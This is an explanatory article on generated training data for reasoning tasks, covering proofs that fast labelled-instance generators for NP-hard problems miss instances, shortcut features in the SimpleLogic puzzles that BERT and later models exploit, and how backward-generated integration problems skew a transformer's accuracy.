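Better rewrite rules could have removed the leak in the query-containment data, but Yehuda and colleagues also proved that some gaps can't be fixed this way. If a problem is hard enough, and the widely believed conjecture NP ≠ coNP is true, every fast generator of correctly labelled instances leaves some instances out.

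### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

Satisfiability is the standard example of a hard problem. Each formula is a list of clauses such as (x or not y or z), and a solution must make every clause true. For a formula with 300 variables, a solution's 300 values prove that the formula is satisfiable, and a computer can check them in one pass. These values are a *certificate*, extra information that lets a fast procedure confirm the label. A procedure is fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's length. The certificate's length must also grow no faster than some fixed power of the instance's length.

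*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every positive instance has a certificate, and *coNP* is the class in which every negative instance has one. Satisfiability is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is in coNP. Trying all 2^300 choices of values for a formula with 300 variables would prove that it has no solution, but the record would be far too long to count as a certificate. A chain of deductions ending in a contradiction is sometimes much shorter. *Disjoint NP-Pairs and Propositional Proof Systems* (Glaßer, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) presents the classic result that some proof method has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula if and only if NP = coNP.

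A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In the strictest version of the definition, a fast translation turns each formula into a single instance of the problem with the same label. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as satisfiability or query containment, is *NP-complete*. If any NP-hard problem had certificates for both labels, every problem in NP would too, and NP would equal coNP.

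Most researchers believe that NP ≠ coNP, but no one has proved it. A proof would also show that P, the class of problems with fast solvers, does not equal NP, because if P = NP, swapping each solver's "yes" and "no" would solve the coNP problems too, and NP would equal coNP. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 28 November 2026) still described P versus NP as unsolved. A few days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks the original question will take new methods.

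### The random bits as a certificate

Yehuda and colleagues call a generator a *sampler* and define it as a randomized program that takes a size n and outputs an instance of that size with its correct label. The definition covers planting, rewriting and any mixture of methods. A generator is *efficient* if it runs in polynomial time. It is *complete* if, for every size above some threshold, it has a nonzero chance of producing every instance of that size, positive or negative.

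Completeness is a weak requirement. For connectivity, generating Erdős–Rényi graphs and labelling them with a search is both efficient and complete, even though it almost never produces a pair of ten-point cliques.

The proof that NP-hard problems have no such generator rests on the random bits that the program uses:

1. An efficient generator draws some random bits r and outputs an instance w with the label "no".
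2. The generator has only polynomial time to draw bits, so r is short enough to be a certificate.
3. Anyone who has both w and r can run the generator again, using r in place of fresh random bits. It will output w and "no" again.
4. The generator never mislabels an instance, so this rerun proves that w is negative. The same argument works for "yes".

Every instance that the generator can produce therefore has a certificate for its label. If the generator were complete, every instance of the problem would have one, apart from a finite number of small instances that a checker could look up in a table. The problem would then be in both NP and coNP. If NP ≠ coNP, as conjectured, no NP-hard problem is in both, so no efficient generator for an NP-hard problem is complete.

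Working out the certificate r from w alone may be infeasible, but membership in NP only requires that a certificate exists.

Sanchis (1990) had already proved the main part of this in *On the complexity of test case generation for NP-hard problems*. As Yehuda and colleagues explain, the 1990 result concerns procedures that can construct every member of a set. No efficient procedure can construct every negative instance of an NP-complete problem unless NP = coNP. Yehuda and colleagues applied the result to training data and extended it to all NP-hard problems.

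For satisfiability, the instances that a fast generator misses must include unsatisfiable formulas. A generator can produce any satisfiable formula by choosing a solution first and then adding only clauses that it satisfies, but no one knows a similarly fast method that can produce every unsatisfiable formula.

Allowing a few wrong labels probably doesn't help. Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999), in *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances*, studied generators that produce each instance about as often as a uniform draw would and attach a solution to the positive ones. If such a generator were always right on an NP-complete problem, NP would equal coNP. If it sometimes output a positive instance without its solution, but only in a vanishing share of that instance's appearances, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level.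 Most researchers think both outcomes are unlikely.

### Two generators for the clique problem

Yehuda and colleagues illustrate how a generator can make a problem easier with the clique problem, an NP-complete problem that asks whether a graph contains a clique of k points. Suppose a generator makes only planar graphs, which can be drawn without any lines crossing. No planar graph contains a clique of five points, so the answer is "no" whenever k is five or more. For smaller k, a program can check every group of k points, and a graph of 100 points has at most about 3.9 million such groups. A model could therefore score 100% on this generator's output and still fail to find larger cliques in other graphs.

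The planar restriction is severe, but a generator with far wider coverage can also produce an easy task. Such a generator could make a positive instance by picking k points, joining every pair of them and adding other lines at random. This can produce every graph that has a k-clique. It could make a negative instance by dividing the points into k − 1 groups and drawing lines only between different groups. A clique can't include two points from the same group, so the largest clique has at most k − 1 points.

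Recognising either kind of graph among all graphs is NP-complete, but Glaßer and colleagues point out that a polynomial-time method can tell the two kinds apart. The method can use a quantity introduced by László Lovász, which a computer can approximate quickly. This quantity is never smaller than the size of the largest clique, and never larger than the smallest number of groups into which the points can be divided so that no line joins two points in the same group. It is therefore at least k for the positive instances and at most k − 1 for the negative ones, so a cut-off at k − ½ labels them all correctly.

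The same cut-off fails on a graph of 15 points, made of three rings of five with every point joined to all the points in the other two rings. The largest clique has six points, two from each ring, and the Lovász quantity is 3√5, or about 6.71. For the question of whether the graph has a clique of seven, the cut-off is 6.5, so the method wrongly outputs "yes". No test set from the generator could expose this error, because the generator's negative instances for k = 7 can always be divided into six or fewer groups with no internal lines, and this graph needs nine.

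### Whether the remaining task can be NP-hard

Yehuda and colleagues also conclude from the certificates that if NP ≠ coNP, labelling the instances that an efficient generator does produce is never NP-hard. Whether this follows depends on the definition of NP-hard.

Under the strict definition of NP-hardness, which uses *many-one reductions*, the problem of labelling a fast generator's instances cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. Suppose a fast translation turned every formula into an instance that the generator can produce, with the same label. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a certificate that it has no solution, namely the random bits that generate its translated instance, so NP would equal coNP. Glaßer and colleagues give the general version for *disjoint NP-pairs*, which are pairs of sets in NP with no members in common, such as a generator's positive and negative outputs.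 They show that NP ≠ coNP if and only if no disjoint NP-pair is NP-hard in the many-one sense.

A looser definition uses *Turing reductions*, in which a program can request the labels of many instances and use each label to choose the next instance. Some of these instances may be ones that the generator never produces, whatever random bits it uses. A model that is perfect on the generator's output could label those instances in any way, so the proof no longer works.

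Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, found a task that shows why this matters. The input is two formulas, exactly one of which is satisfiable, and the question is whether it is the first. Both answers have certificates, since a solution to either formula settles the matter. Yet anyone with a perfect method for this task could use it to solve satisfiability:

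1. Make two copies of a formula, and set the first variable to true in one copy and false in the other.
2. Ask which copy is satisfiable, and keep that one. If exactly one is satisfiable, the answer is correct. If both are, either choice will do.
3. Repeat for the remaining variables, then check whether the chosen values satisfy the original formula.

So certificates for both labels are not enough to rule out NP-hardness when the task covers only some inputs. This example isn't quite a generator's task, because no known certificate shows that an input contains exactly one satisfiable formula. For a generator's output, the random bits also certify that the instance belongs to the task. Even and colleagues conjectured that no task with this extra property is NP-hard in the Turing sense. The conjecture implies NP ≠ coNP, but no one has shown that it follows from NP ≠ coNP, and Glaßer and colleagues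 still listed it as open in 2014.

The theorem about missing instances does not depend on this conjecture. If the generator were complete, every instance one could ask about would have a certificate, so the proof works for both definitions.

Even a task that is not NP-hard can be extremely difficult. Suppose a generator picks two large primes, p and q, with p smaller than q, and multiplies them to get N. It then picks a number k and writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly if N has a factor between 2 and k. The generator can label the formula by checking whether k is at least p. But anyone who could label all such formulas quickly could find p by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, which requires labelling about 1,024 formulas if p has 1,024 binary digits.

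In factoring, the generator has an advantage because it chooses the factors and multiplies them, while a solver sees only the product. Karg and colleagues noted in 1999 that factoring had a good generator but no known efficient solver, and that the RSA encryption system relied on this difficulty. *Proof Complexity and Feasible Interpolation* (2025) uses RSA to derive disjoint NP-pairs that are hard to separate if certain cryptographic conjectures are true. Nobody has proved that any disjoint NP-pair is hard to separate, and such a proof would imply P ≠ NP.

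### A language whose labels follow the first bit

At the other extreme, Yehuda and colleagues describe a problem that is supposed to be NP-hard but becomes trivial under every efficient generator. They start with a set of bit strings, L₁, whose members fast generators almost never produce. The chance that an efficiently generated string of length n belongs to L₁ goes to zero as n grows. They then put one more bit in front of each string and define the label like this:

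| First bit | Is the rest of the string in L₁? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Positive |
| 0 | No | Negative |
| 1 | Yes | Negative |
| 0 | Yes | Positive |

Nearly every string an efficient generator produces falls in the first two rows, where a first bit of 1 means positive and 0 means negative. A model that read only that bit would score close to 100% on a test set from the same generator, even though it would be wrong on every string in the last two rows. Testing it with another efficient generator would not reveal these errors.

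This example is less well supported than the theorem about missing instances, because the published proof doesn't show that L₁ is NP-hard. The proof builds L₁ from strings that a slower program can generate but faster programs almost never generate.

There is also reason to doubt that L₁ is NP-hard in the many-one sense. If it were, a fast translation would turn every satisfiable formula into a member of L₁. A generator could then plant a solution in a formula, translate the formula and get a member of L₁ every time, which is supposed to be impossible. The only exception would be a translation that makes these strings so much shorter than the formulas that the generator's running time is no longer polynomial in the length of its output. The first-bit problem therefore illustrates how a label can become trivial on everything that fast generators produce, but it has not been shown to be NP-hard.

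### How much the missing instances matter

Yehuda and colleagues' theorem implies that an efficient generator for an NP-hard problem misses at least one instance at infinitely many sizes. It doesn't show how many instances are missing or whether a model would get them wrong, so their description of such generators as "hopelessly biased" is stronger than the theorem supports.

The share of instances that a fast generator leaves out can be negligible. For example, a problem's instances might be strings of bits. If the first half of a string is all zeros, the second half encodes a formula and the label is whether the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise, the label is "no". This problem is NP-complete, but at a length of 200 bits, only one string in 2^100 contains a formula. A fast generator can produce all the others with correct labels, so if every string is weighted equally, leaving out the formulas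 would have no noticeable effect on accuracy.

The theorem also doesn't apply to instances of any fixed size, because a program could store the labels of a finite set of instances in a table. So the theorem cannot explain the LSTM's lower accuracy on two-condition queries.

Gaps that matter in practice probably come more often from a generator's design than from the limit this theorem proves. Connectivity isn't NP-hard and has an efficient complete generator, but the models that Ye and colleagues trained on generated graphs still failed on chains and cliques. An incomplete generator can still be useful. *Generating hard and diverse test sets for NP-hard graph problems* (1995) gives efficient generators for several graph problems, with proofs about the diversity of their instances.

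The theorem doesn't cover slow generators. A generator that draws random formulas and runs a solver on each can produce every formula, but the solver may take exponential time. If a fast program rewrites a fixed list of seeds that a solver has already labelled, the theorem still applies, because a checker can store the list. If the solver has to label new seeds as the instances get larger, the whole procedure is no longer efficient, so the theorem doesn't apply.

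Training without labels is another exception, which Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model can propose values for a formula's variables and receive a reward if they satisfy every clause, so nobody needs to know in advance whether the formula is satisfiable. But a bare answer of "unsatisfiable" can't be checked as quickly, and measuring accuracy still requires a labelled test set.

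### Satisfiability data matched to a benchmark

In May 2026, Gal and colleagues proposed a practical way to get more useful training data from fast generators. Their program plants solutions and contradictions, as described earlier, but also makes the formulas resemble those in a chosen benchmark. It copies the benchmark's clause lengths, how unevenly its variables appear, and how many terms (variables or their negations) in each clause are true under a reference set of values.

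To build a satisfiable formula, the program first picks a value for every variable. For each clause, it draws the number of true terms from the benchmark's distribution, chooses the variables, and then negates them as needed to get that number. If x is true, y is false and z is true, a clause that needs two true terms could be (x or not y or not z). For an unsatisfiable formula, the program starts with a block of contradictory clauses and adds more clauses in the same way, using the distribution from the benchmark's unsatisfiable formulas.

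The program took 7.4 milliseconds to make one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula with 200 variables, which was 71 times faster than drawing random formulas and solving them. With 250 variables, it took 9.3 milliseconds and was 438 times faster.

The benefit for accuracy was much smaller. After training on 10,000 generated formulas, the main network correctly labelled 64.0% of the 200 formulas in the benchmark's easy test set, half of which are satisfiable. The standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. The network was clearly better than guessing, but it still mislabelled more than a third of these formulas, which have at most 40 variables.

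When Gal and colleagues trained the same network on planted formulas that did not match the benchmark, its accuracy stayed just above chance however much data they used. Efficient generators produced both kinds of data, so the theorem applies to both and gives no basis for predicting which will be more useful for training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching the benchmark, though, because the two generators also built their contradictions differently.

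The network also proposes values for the variables, and on satisfiable formulas in the easy set these satisfied 94.2% of the clauses. Random values satisfy 87.5% of three-variable clauses on average, and a solution must satisfy every clause, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Adding 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own training data raised the percentage of clauses satisfied from 94.3% to 95.1%.

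Matching the benchmark's statistics does not fill the gap in coverage, because every unsatisfiable formula from this generator still contains a full contradictory block. With two variables per clause, the block consists of four clauses that use the same two variables with every combination of negations, so the program could never produce this formula:

(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or z), (not x or not z).

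The first two clauses force x to be true, and the last two then require z to be both true and false. The formula is unsatisfiable, but no pair of variables appears with all four combinations of negations.

The block is also a certificate that a program can find by scanning the clauses, which makes the generated task solvable in polynomial time.

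## Surface statistics that give away the label

A model can fail on much of the problem space even when the generator of its training data can produce every instance. In their 2022 study of SimpleLogic, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on the puzzles about Alice. BERT is tiny by current standards and its scores are outdated, but the study is unusually informative because the researchers first proved that the network could solve every puzzle. They also traced part of its failure to simple counts, such as the number of rules in a puzzle.

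### A puzzle, and a network built to solve it

One of the puzzles they print has 66 rules and three facts, which are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely. The question is whether she is dull. *Forward chaining* answers it in rounds. In each round, the solver finds every rule whose conditions it already knows to be true and adds that rule's conclusion to what it knows:

1. "If lonely, then tame" adds tame. Other rules add hypocritical and homely.
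2. "If tame, then friendly" adds friendly. Other rules add helpless, perfect and proud.
3. "If friendly, then dull" adds dull, so the answer is "yes".

If a round adds nothing new and the queried adjective is still missing, the answer is "no". This puzzle has a *reasoning depth* of 3, because the shortest proof takes three steps. For a "no" puzzle, the depth is how far a backward search from the query must go to rule out every possible proof.

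Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand to carry out forward chaining. The first layer stores each rule as three conditions and a conclusion, filling any unused condition with a dummy that is always true. Each later layer matches every condition to a conclusion that names the same adjective. The condition receives a value of at least 0.8 if that adjective has been proved and at most 0.2 if not. The layer then adds the rule's three values. The total is at least 2.4 if all three conditions are proved and at most 2.2 otherwise, so a cut-off between 2.2 and 2.4 shows whether the rule applies.

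A network built this way with n layers solves every puzzle that needs up to n − 2 steps. The standard BERT has 12 layers, enough for ten steps, and the hand-built version solved every puzzle. So if a trained BERT fails, the network's size is not the reason.

### Two ways to sample the puzzles

The researchers wrote two generators. *Rule-Priority* makes the puzzle first and then works out the answer:

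1. Pick between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150.
2. Pick a number of rules, up to four times the number of adjectives, and a number of facts.
3. Fill each rule with one to three random conditions and a random conclusion.
4. Choose the facts and the query at random.
5. Label the puzzle by forward chaining.

*Label-Priority* decides what is true first and then writes rules to match:

1. Pick the adjectives and split them into ordered levels.
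2. Mark each adjective true or false at random.
3. Give each adjective above the first level a rule whose conditions all come from the level just below and have the same mark as the adjective.
4. Add random rules, rejecting any that would prove a false adjective from true ones.
5. Use the true adjectives in the first level as the facts, and pick a query at random. Its mark is the label.

The labels are correct because step 3 gives every true adjective a proof and step 4 keeps the false ones from getting one.

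Zhang and colleagues say that both samplers can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic. That is true of Rule-Priority, but probably not of Label-Priority. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, describe Label-Priority's steps in more detail, and those steps can't produce some puzzles. Suppose the only fact is that Alice is happy, and the only rules that prove "kind" or "smart" are "if happy, then kind" and "if happy and kind, then smart". "Happy" has to be in the first level and "kind" in the second, but Label-Priority needs the conditions for "smart" to come from a single level. So only a model trained on Rule-Priority gives a clean test of what happens when the training generator covers every puzzle.

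### Accuracy at each depth

The researchers collected 80,000 puzzles per depth from each sampler and trained one copy of BERT on each set. They trained another copy on a mixture of the two. The table gives the accuracies in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
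| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | LP* (altered Label-Priority) | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

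The network trained on Rule-Priority averaged 98.6% accuracy on puzzles from that sampler and 88.2% on puzzles from Label-Priority, with each depth weighted equally. Nearly all of the drop came from the deeper puzzles. At depth 6, its accuracy was 95.5% on Rule-Priority and 57.3% on Label-Priority.

The network trained on Label-Priority puzzles averaged 99.7% accuracy on that kind of puzzle but only 66.5% on Rule-Priority puzzles. Its lowest score was 53.0% on Rule-Priority puzzles at depth 2, compared with 99.9% on Label-Priority puzzles at the same depth. Some of the overall drop may come from puzzles that Label-Priority never produces, which are probably common in Rule-Priority data, where the rules mix adjectives freely.

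The network trained on a mixture of both samplers fell to 55.2% at depth 6 on LP*, a slightly altered Label-Priority, although the mixed training had seemed to fix the problem. According to Vompa and Tammet, LP* contains more circular chains of rules. It also allows some true conditions in the rule that step 3 writes for a false adjective, whereas the original allowed only false ones.

### How a count can predict the answer

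In Rule-Priority data, 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules have the answer "yes", compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A program that answered "yes" to every 80-rule puzzle would therefore get 92.7% of them right without reading the rules. Zhang and colleagues call a cue like the number of rules a *statistical feature*, meaning a simple count or average that correlates with the label without determining it.

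Puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "yes" because adding a rule can never undo a proof, a property logicians call *monotonicity*. For example, the puzzle about whether Alice is dull mentions 27 adjectives. With only the first 20 rules, its three facts lead to four true adjectives, counting the facts themselves. With the first 40 rules they lead to 14, and with all 66 they lead to 23. Answering "yes" for every one of the 27 adjectives would then be right 85% of the time.

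A less obvious feature is the *branching factor*, the average length of a puzzle's rules and facts, with each fact counted as a rule of length one. A rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one, so puzzles whose rules are longer on average are less likely to have a provable query. In Rule-Priority data, the share of "yes" answers falls as the branching factor rises.

Zhang and colleagues argue that statistical features are inherent in logical reasoning, because monotonicity holds regardless of the sampler. They expect the number of rules to predict the label in any dataset not deliberately built to prevent it, and they found this pattern in puzzles from both samplers and in uniformly drawn puzzles. But monotonicity describes the effect of adding a rule to a fixed puzzle. Different puzzles also differ in other ways, which can cancel or reverse that effect.

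The number of facts should also favour "yes", since an extra fact can't undo a proof either. Its correlation with a "yes" label was 0.123 in the Rule-Priority data that Vompa and Tammet generated, but −0.171 in their Label-Priority data. So monotonicity makes it likely that some feature will be informative, but it doesn't determine which one, or whether it will favour "yes" or "no".

A feature that helps under one sampler can therefore be useless or misleading under another. In Vompa and Tammet's Rule-Priority data, the number of rules that conclude the queried adjective correlated with the label at 0.486, the strongest correlation of the ten features they measured. In Label-Priority data, the correlation was only 0.090, probably because that sampler gives every adjective above the first level its own rule, whether the adjective is true or false. A network that had learned to answer "yes"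 when many rules lead to the query would do well on Rule-Priority but get little help from that shortcut on Label-Priority.

Even balancing the data by depth can create a cue. Zhang and colleagues measured the depth of "no" puzzles by searching backwards from the query. When Vompa and Tammet balanced random puzzles this way, forward chaining on most of the "no" puzzles ran out of new conclusions after only a few rounds. A "yes" puzzle of depth 6 needs six rounds, so a puzzle that keeps producing new conclusions is more likely to have the answer "yes". For their own experiments, Vompa and Tammet balanced the "no" puzzles by the number of rounds of forward chaining instead.

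### Taking the number of rules out of the data

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data, with the same size and spread of rule counts as the original. For each rule count up to 80, half the puzzles had the answer "yes".

The researchers balanced the labels by discarding puzzles, so they had to generate many more than they kept. At 80 rules, only 7.3% of the original 2,322 puzzles were negative, so keeping equal numbers of each label left 339. To keep the original number of 80-rule puzzles, they would need to start with nearly seven times as many. Balancing everything up to 80 rules took ten times the original data, or 5.6 million puzzles, and 20 hours on a 40-core processor. They estimated that going up to 110 rules would take more than 100 times the data.

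At depth 6, the original network's accuracy fell from 95.5% on ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles to 88.3% on the balanced ones. Some of this drop may have occurred because discarding puzzles left a harder set, so Zhang and colleagues go a little too far when they say it can only mean that the network was using the number of rules. A network trained on the balanced data also did worse on the balanced puzzles, falling from 97.0% to 94.4%. The original network's drop was 4.6 percentage points larger, and this difference is a better estimate of how much it relied on the number of rules.

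Balancing also raised accuracy with the other sampler, from 57.3% to 68.1% on Label-Priority puzzles of depth 6. This is a sizeable gain from removing one feature, but it closes only about a quarter of the gap to 100%. The study reports one figure per setting, so it is unclear how much the result would vary across training runs.

Balancing several features at once is harder because together they predict the label better. If a share p of the puzzles in some group are positive, and p is more than half, balancing the group without shrinking it takes at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times the data. Zhang and colleagues worked this out for one combination of three features:

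| Puzzles with | Share positive | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 times |
| 15 facts, that branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are lower bounds, since other combinations could be even more lopsided. The researchers conclude that removing statistical features jointly is computationally infeasible.

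The calculation assumes that the data must be balanced by discarding puzzles. Vompa and Tammet found a much more efficient method, which is to edit them. To turn a "yes" puzzle into a "no" puzzle, their program removes rules or facts until the proof fails. It usually replaces each removed rule with one that has the same conclusion but doesn't restore the proof. To turn a "no" puzzle into a "yes" puzzle, it adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. Each puzzle then has a near-copy with the opposite label. This only doubles the data, yet in Rule-Priority it cut the correlation between the number of rules and the label from 0.277 to 0.019. The correlation between the number of rules that conclude the query and the label fell from 0.486 to 0.131.

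Low correlations don't guarantee that the cues are gone. In the edited copies, more rules made "yes" less likely, which cancels out the opposite trend in the originals. As Vompa and Tammet acknowledge, a network that could tell edited puzzles from originals could still use the number of rules to predict the answer within each half.

### Whether the network had learned to reason

The drops in accuracy between samplers show that BERT had no method that works on all of SimpleLogic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had not learned to reason, but a network could also fail this test if it reasoned correctly on some puzzles and guessed on the rest.

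Suppose a network carries out three rounds of forward chaining correctly and then, if it still hasn't found the answer, guesses from cues that work in Rule-Priority data. It would do very well on both samplers up to depth 3. On deeper puzzles, it would stay accurate on Rule-Priority and get worse on Label-Priority. The network trained on Rule-Priority showed much the same pattern, scoring 96.0% on Label-Priority at depth 3 and 57.3% at depth 6. Zhang and colleagues point out that its accuracy never reached 100%, even on shallow puzzles from its own sampler. This is weak evidence against partial reasoning, since a network that approximates a correct procedure could also make occasional mistakes.

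The network trained on Label-Priority was nearly perfect on that sampler's depth-2 puzzles but close to chance on Rule-Priority's depth-2 puzzles, so a limit on depth can't explain its failure. Its method could still have been partly correct in some other way. For example, it might have followed chains properly only when all of a rule's conditions came from one level.

Vompa and Tammet's small networks seem to use a method that works on only some puzzles. On Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 6, a four-layer network got 92% right when every rule had one condition and 60% when every rule had three. Vompa and Tammet suggest that such networks merge rules, turning "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C". Merging can halve the length of a chain at each layer, so four layers are enough for six steps. But when rules have several conditions, the number of merged rules can grow exponentially.

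The number of conditions doesn't explain the gap between the samplers, though. Label-Priority rules average 1.68 conditions, fewer than the 2.00 in ordinary Rule-Priority puzzles. The same network scored 57% on Label-Priority at depth 6 and 81% on Rule-Priority.

A drop in accuracy between samplers could therefore come from either a shortcut or a partly correct procedure. The balancing experiment is better evidence of a shortcut because it changed how well one cue predicted the label and compared puzzles of the same depth. It suggests that BERT relied on the number of rules for some of its answers at depth 6, but it doesn't show how BERT found the others.

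### Newer models on the same puzzles

Vompa and Tammet's study, published in May 2026, is the closest repetition of the original experiment. They trained small transformers from scratch on Rule-Priority puzzles and tested them on both samplers. The gap was there again, but they were able to close it. These are the accuracies for puzzles within SimpleLogic's limits, when the network answered without writing out any steps:

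| Network and training | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, trained on answers only | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| 8 layers, also trained to write out proofs | 92.6% | 66.3% |
| The same, with every part of the puzzle visible to every other part | 98.4% | 81.0% |
| The same, with edited puzzles added | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| The same, with 24 layers | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| The same, with 128 layers | 100.0% | 100.0% |

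Adding the edited puzzles raised the Label-Priority score by 4.7 points but left the Rule-Priority score at 98.4%, so a same-generator test would not have shown the improvement.

Extra layers helped only when the network also learned to write out proofs. A 16-layer network without that training scored 52.3% on Rule-Priority itself, while the 128-layer network trained on proofs was almost perfect on LP* as well. So a network can learn to solve SimpleLogic from generated examples, although doing so took proof training and far more than BERT's 12 layers. The 128-layer network's accuracy still fell to 78.0% on Label-Priority puzzles with up to 60 adjectives and depths of 7 to 12, which were beyond anything in its training data.

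Larger language models can show the gap too. In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 logic puzzles from a third sampler. They also tested the models on simplified Rule-Priority and Label-Priority puzzles, in which every rule had one condition and no proof took more than three steps. At depth 3, Llama-3.2-3B scored 97.2% on puzzles from the sampler it was trained on, 85.6% on Rule-Priority and 68.8% on Label-Priority. Ministral-8B scored 98.4%, 98.0% and 97.2% on the same three tests. Each figure comes from about 250 puzzles, so Ministral's small drop could be due to chance.

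Ariyani and colleagues traced some of the errors to differences unrelated to logic. Label-Priority sometimes repeats a rule, and both older samplers list the facts last, while the training sampler scatters them among the rules. Moving the facts to the front lowered one model's accuracy on Rule-Priority by up to 14 points. Training on puzzles with the facts in varied positions made the model less sensitive to their order, but its accuracy on the deepest Label-Priority puzzles fell.

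They also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It scored at least 98.0% at every depth on all three samplers. Vompa and Tammet saw a similar benefit from written reasoning in open models of about 30 billion parameters. These models did no better than chance on Label-Priority puzzles from depth 2 onwards when they had to answer directly, but Qwen 3 scored above 90% on both samplers when it could write out its steps. Neither o3-mini nor the open models were fine-tuned on the puzzles for these tests, so the results show that the puzzles have become easy for some models, but not whether training on a single generator still leaves a gap.

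Several models still had difficulty with longer chains in 2026. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight models on a balanced set of yes-or-no problems. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12 but was near chance by depth 22. This pattern would be expected from a procedure that works until the chain gets too long, and a test set of shallow problems would not have revealed the limit.

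Training on a particular generator can also make a small model look as capable as a much larger one. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters on generated logic problems. The model got 40% right at depth 28. Of the six larger general-purpose models in the comparison, only Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 100 times as many parameters, did as well. These scores are rough because there were only 30 problems per depth. The paper describes the small model's gains as "distribution-specific".

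## Problems built backwards from their answers

The number of rules in a puzzle can help a model guess a yes-or-no answer. When the answer is a formula, a generator can start from the answer and work back to the problem, which affects what the problem looks like. In symbolic integration, this can make a large difference.

Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules, so a computer can do it almost instantly. Integration is much harder. Some short functions, such as e^(x²), have no integral among the *elementary functions*, those built from powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. But anyone can check a candidate integral by differentiating it.

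### Three ways to make an integral

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a transformer, small by current standards, to read a function and write its integral. They made the training data with three generators:

- *Forward generation* draws a random function and runs SymPy, a free computer algebra program, to integrate it. For arccos(x), the answer is x·arccos(x) − √(1 − x²). The generator discards any function that SymPy can't integrate.
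- *Backward generation* draws a random function as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. If the answer is e^x·sin(x²), the problem is e^x·sin(x²) + 2x·e^x·cos(x²).
- *Integration by parts* draws two random functions, F and G, with derivatives f and g, and uses the rule ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG. If the integral of fG is already in the data, the rule gives the integral of Fg. With F = x and G = sin(x), fG is sin(x), whose integral is −cos(x), so the integral of x·cos(x) is x·sin(x) + cos(x).

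The generators produce problems and answers of very different lengths, counted here in symbols:

| Generator | Average length of problem | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 17.5 | 26.4 |

Backward problems are long because differentiating a product or a nested function copies parts of it, as the example with e^x shows. Forward problems are short partly because long random functions rarely have an elementary integral, so the generator discards most of them.

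A backward generator rarely produces a short problem with a long answer. For example, the integral of x³·sin(x) is −x³·cos(x) + 3x²·sin(x) + 6x·cos(x) − 6·sin(x). To produce this problem, the generator would have to draw all four terms with exactly these coefficients, so that nearly everything cancels when it differentiates them. If the last coefficient were 5 instead of 6, the problem would be x³·sin(x) + cos(x).

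### Accuracy on another generator's problems

Lample and Charton trained four models on different mixtures of the data and tested each on all three kinds of problem. They scored a problem as solved if any of the model's 50 likeliest answers was correct (a "beam size" of 50):

| Trained on | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
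| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

When allowed 50 answers per problem, the model trained on backward data solved 99.7% of new backward problems but only 27.5% of forward ones. It failed on simple functions like x⁵·sin(x). Allowing 50 answers raises the scores above what they would be in ordinary use. With one answer per problem, the backward-trained model solved 18.9% of the forward problems, and the forward-trained model solved 10.9% of the backward ones.

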